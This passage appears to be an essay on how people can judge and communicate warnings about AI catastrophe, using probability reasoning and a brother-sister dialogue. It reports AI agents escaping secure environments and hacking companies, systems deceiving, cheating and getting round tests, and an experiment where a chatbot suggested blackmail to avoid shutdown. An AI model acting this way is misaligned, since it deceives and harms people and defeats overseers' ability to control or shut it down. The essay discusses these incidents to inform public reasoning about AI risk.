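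Both men could be right about different questions. Dutilh Novaes reports that discussion reliably helps groups with problems that have a definite answer, as in mathematics, but that there is no conclusive evidence that it helps with matters of judgment. Whether an AI system can do things its makers never intended is closer to a problem with a definite answer, while whether governments would react in time is closer to a matter of judgment. A speaker should therefore expect his arguments to help most with the technical parts of his claim, and his listener will still have to rely on someone's judgment for the rest.

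She may also be no better prepared for the next argument she hears. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations made people believe fewer false claims but gave them no lasting skill in recognising such claims.

### Evidence the listener can check

A listener who doubts a speaker's motives or state of mind can still check a documented incident independently. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In an interview published in February 2026 (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*), Bengio said that several of his concerns had been only theoretical a year earlier, but that researchers had since seen early signs of AI systems deceiving, cheating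 and being aware of their situation.

New technologies often go wrong before people learn to control them, so incidents of this kind may happen even if developers are going to fix the problems in time. Suppose the incidents had a 50 per cent chance of happening in that case, and a 90 per cent chance if AI were heading for catastrophe. Seeing them would multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.8, which would raise a listener's estimate of its probability from 5 per cent to only about 9 per cent.

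Speakers can also make good evidence less convincing by sensationalizing it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until its maker, Drew Spartz, changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views. Someone who clicks on that title and then learns that the threat came from an experiment may feel cheated, even if everything in the video is true. Someone warning a friend doesn't need to attract viewers, so he can begin by explaining what the experimenters had set up.

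### One step at a time

Listeners often find it easier to doubt the speaker than to accept a conclusion that would overturn much of what they believe. Sperber and colleagues give an example. You think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom you trust, tells you that he is only 22. Hardly anyone qualifies so young, so you must either stop believing that Gil is a doctor or doubt Lucy. You will probably make whichever change disturbs your other beliefs less. Similarly, a woman whose brother tells her that AI will kill everyone has to revise her expectations about her career, her children and her government, or decide that he is overwrought.

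If the expert asserts each step of his argument separately, a listener can accept some steps and reject others without deciding whether he is sane. She can also trust him more on the steps he knows about. According to Sperber and colleagues, people check a new claim only against the few beliefs that the conversation brings to mind, so it helps to remind her of relevant things she already accepts, such as how often companies release products with known faults.

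Salespeople also get customers to agree to one small step at a time, and the technique works for bad products. Someone who has said "probably" to five steps in a row may feel she has to accept the conclusion, even if all five are unlikely to be true together. The speaker should ask her for a probability at each step and multiply them with her. He should also invite her to add steps, because he chose the list and may have left out the one where his argument is weakest.

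### Forecasts that can fail

A speaker who writes down predictions about nearer events gives listeners a record to judge him by. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, makes predictions every year and later grades them. His past predictions include that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm and that an open-source model would overtake one of OpenAI's best. These are useful evidence that he understands the industry, but he chose to mention successes, and neither prediction bears on whether people will lose control of AI.

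A prediction tests the warning only if it is more likely to come true when the danger is real than when it isn't. "AI will get better at mathematics" is a poor choice, since a person who thinks AI is harmless would expect that too. "An AI system outside a test will stop its operators from shutting it down" is much better. The speaker should also say in advance how far he would lower his estimate of the danger if the event didn't happen, because otherwise he can explain the failure away.

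The worried and sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project discovered that good predictions of this kind are hard to find. Seeing no warning signs is also weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system would hide them.

### Paying a price

A person who gives up money or a career to warn others is probably sincere, though they may still be wrong. Companies can make sacrifices too. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next leading model by six weeks, until January, and asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. A delay is expensive for a company in a race, so this is some evidence that Anthropic is worried. But six weeks is short, and a wait required by law would presumably hold back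 its rivals as well. Self-interest would be a much poorer explanation if Anthropic had stopped for a year while its rivals continued.

Sacrifices that someone has already made can also make him a less reliable witness. An engineer who left a good job over the danger would find it painful to learn that he had been wrong, so his continued worry three years later is weaker evidence to his friends than his original decision to leave. For most people, the most useful sacrifice is time. A speaker who has spent several weekends looking for flaws in his own argument, and can describe the best objections he found, is less likely to be giving a mistaken warning.

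### Institutions that report disagreement

A listener who hears the same warning from several friends can't easily tell whether they all got it from one author or how many experts disagree. An institution that collects evidence from many people and publishes their disagreements can tell her both. Alexander's example is medicine, where sensible doctors ignore exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, and wait for organisations whose job is to evaluate them.

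The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, a series commissioned by the countries that attended a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), states that more than 100 experts contributed to it and that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The experts had full control over the content.

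The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by AI Governance Tracker, concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for a full loss of control, though they are improving in relevant ways. It also notes that AI had not yet affected overall employment, and that economists disagree substantially about how many jobs it will eventually replace. Someone willing to exaggerate the danger would probably have left these findings out, so the report's warnings deserve more weight.

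The report has weaknesses as a source. Its chair, Bengio, is one of the best-known people warning about AI, and a suspicious listener will notice. Few people will read 220 pages. It appeared ten months ago, in February 2026, and AI changes quickly, so what it says about "current systems" may not apply to those released since. Sperber and colleagues also warn that some institutions exist to protect an established authority, and a listener who thinks all international bodies are like that won't be persuaded by another one. A speaker can still use the report to check whether he is claiming more than its experts do.

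### Starting with familiar harms

Campaigners often start with jobs or children, the themes that did best when Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people act. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that AI safety groups now also pay popular video makers to cover the subject. One group, ControlAI, got about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration. Some of these videos leave out the direst forecasts and instead discuss how fast AI is improving or how existing systems have behaved unexpectedly.

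Raising one AI risk as a way into another gets people's attention, but it can also hide what the speaker thinks. Suppose a man tells his sister for months that AI threatens her job, and she then learns that he cares mainly about extinction and chose jobs as a way in. She has reason to wonder whether he believed what he said about jobs, and what else he has said for effect. Even if she never finds out, losing jobs to AI is not evidence that people will lose control of it.

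Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, takes the direct approach that Soares also recommends. He told an audience of video makers that when he talks to strangers in bars and airports, he tries to say, "I think we might all die," and they usually want to hear more. This is one man's account of strangers who were willing to chat, and their interest doesn't show that they were convinced. But his account suggests that a speaker can state his main fear without ending the conversation.

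A speaker can reasonably discuss familiar harms if he cares about them for their own sake or if they support a step in his argument. He should mention early on that they are not what worries him most. Other people can then discuss the nearer harms without sharing his fear. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, made a sponsored video with ControlAI, though he says he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

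### A conversation between a brother and sister

Leo is an engineer who tests AI systems. At dinner, his sister Ruth asks how work is going. He tells her that superintelligence is a few years away and will kill everyone, that anyone who understands the technology knows this, and that nobody will stop it. Ruth becomes worried about him and asks whether he has been sleeping.

Her question is reasonable, given what Leo has told her. Suppose she had put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1 per cent. She thinks Leo would talk like this 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 40 per cent of the time if it weren't, since he spends his evenings reading people who say the same. His warning is therefore twice as likely if the danger is real, which should raise her estimate to about 2 per cent. He has also told her that everyone who disagrees, including her, is ignorant.

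Now suppose he answers differently. He says he thinks there is about a one in five chance that AI will kill everyone or take permanent control this century, and he asks where she thinks he is going wrong. He tells her he knows from his job that nobody writes these systems' behaviour line by line and that they sometimes find ways round his tests, but says he knows no more than she does about politics. He mentions the agents that broke out and hacked into companies, and asks her to look it up and tell him if he has exaggerated. He also volunteers that an international panel of experts concluded in February that the systems of the time could not yet escape human control altogether.

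Ruth asks why someone wouldn't just pull the plug. Leo says a company might not notice the problem in time, or might not want to lose the income, and that by then the system could be running in many places. She replies that companies withdraw dangerous products when they start getting sued. He admits this is a fair point and says he doesn't know how fast they would react. They each write down a probability for every step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

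| Step | Leo | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build systems more capable than people this century | 90% | 80% |
| The systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests | 70% | 50% |
| People fail to stop them | 50% | 20% |
| Everyone dies or permanently loses control | 60% | 50% |
| All four | 19% | 4% |

They can now see that they disagree most about whether people would stop a dangerous system, and hardly at all about whether anyone will build one. Leo had planned to spend the evening on how fast AI is improving, which would have been a waste of time.

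Ruth's 4 per cent is higher than the 1 per cent she started with. Either her first figure was too low or she set the probabilities of the steps too high, perhaps because her brother was sitting opposite her. She can check by taking a danger she is sure is imaginary, such as an alien invasion, breaking it into steps and multiplying her guesses for each. If that also comes out at 4 per cent, her figure for AI reflects the method more than the risk.

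Leo writes down a prediction that by the end of next year, independent investigators will confirm that an AI system outside a test stopped its operators from shutting it down. He and Ruth agree that the chance of this is 60 per cent if the world is heading for catastrophe and 20 per cent if it isn't. If it happens, Ruth should raise her probability of catastrophe from 4 to 11 per cent, and Leo should raise his from 19 to 41. If it doesn't, she should lower hers to 2 per cent and he should lower his to about 10.

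Leo has given her several ways to find out if he is wrong. He hasn't persuaded her that catastrophe is likely, and given the evidence she has, he shouldn't have. He didn't start with her job as a translator, though they could have discussed that for its own sake, and he had no sacrifice to point to. Someone with a false belief could copy his manner, but would find it harder to produce real incidents that held up when she checked them, or predictions that kept coming true.

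### What a listener can do

A listener can start by telling the speaker which part of the warning she doubts. If she says, "I believe you're worried, but I'd put the chance of catastrophe at 4 per cent because I think someone would stop it," he can respond to her reason and won't think she doubts his honesty.

A listener shouldn't judge an expert by his manner. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw faces for a tenth of a second rated their trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did. But research on lying shows that even trained observers are bad at spotting it from behaviour. How calm or distressed a speaker seems is also a poor guide to whether he is right. It is more useful to ask him what he would expect to see if he were wrong, and which objection he finds hardest to answer.

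A listener who can't follow the argument can reasonably decline to be persuaded by it, as Alexander does with Velikovsky's. But she should then treat reassuring arguments the same way, however clever they are, and rely instead on the range of expert opinion, including experts she would rather not agree with.

Listeners can easily mistake a low probability for zero, and this can make them greatly underestimate the risk later. Suppose Ruth stays at 4 per cent, and over the next few years two more people warn her, independently of Leo and of each other. If each warning has a likelihood ratio of 6, she should end up at 60 per cent. But if she had dismissed Leo's warning as nonsense and gone back to 0.1 per cent, the same two warnings would take her only to 3.5 per cent. She would also find each new warning easy to dismiss in the same way.

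Ruth could prevent this with a short note giving her estimate, her reason for discounting the warning, and what would make her reconsider. She might write, "Leo, AI catastrophe, 4 per cent. I expect companies or governments would stop it. Look again if one of them tries and fails, or in a year." The reason matters as much as the number. If she remembers that she was counting on people to stop it, she will see that a failed attempt to shut down a system bears on her estimate. She will miss that connection if she remembers only that Leo was being alarmist.

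She can also keep the friendship from depending on the outcome. Häggström was annoyed when friends focused on his feelings instead of the danger. Most people can avoid doing this by asking one real question about the claim before asking how the speaker is coping.
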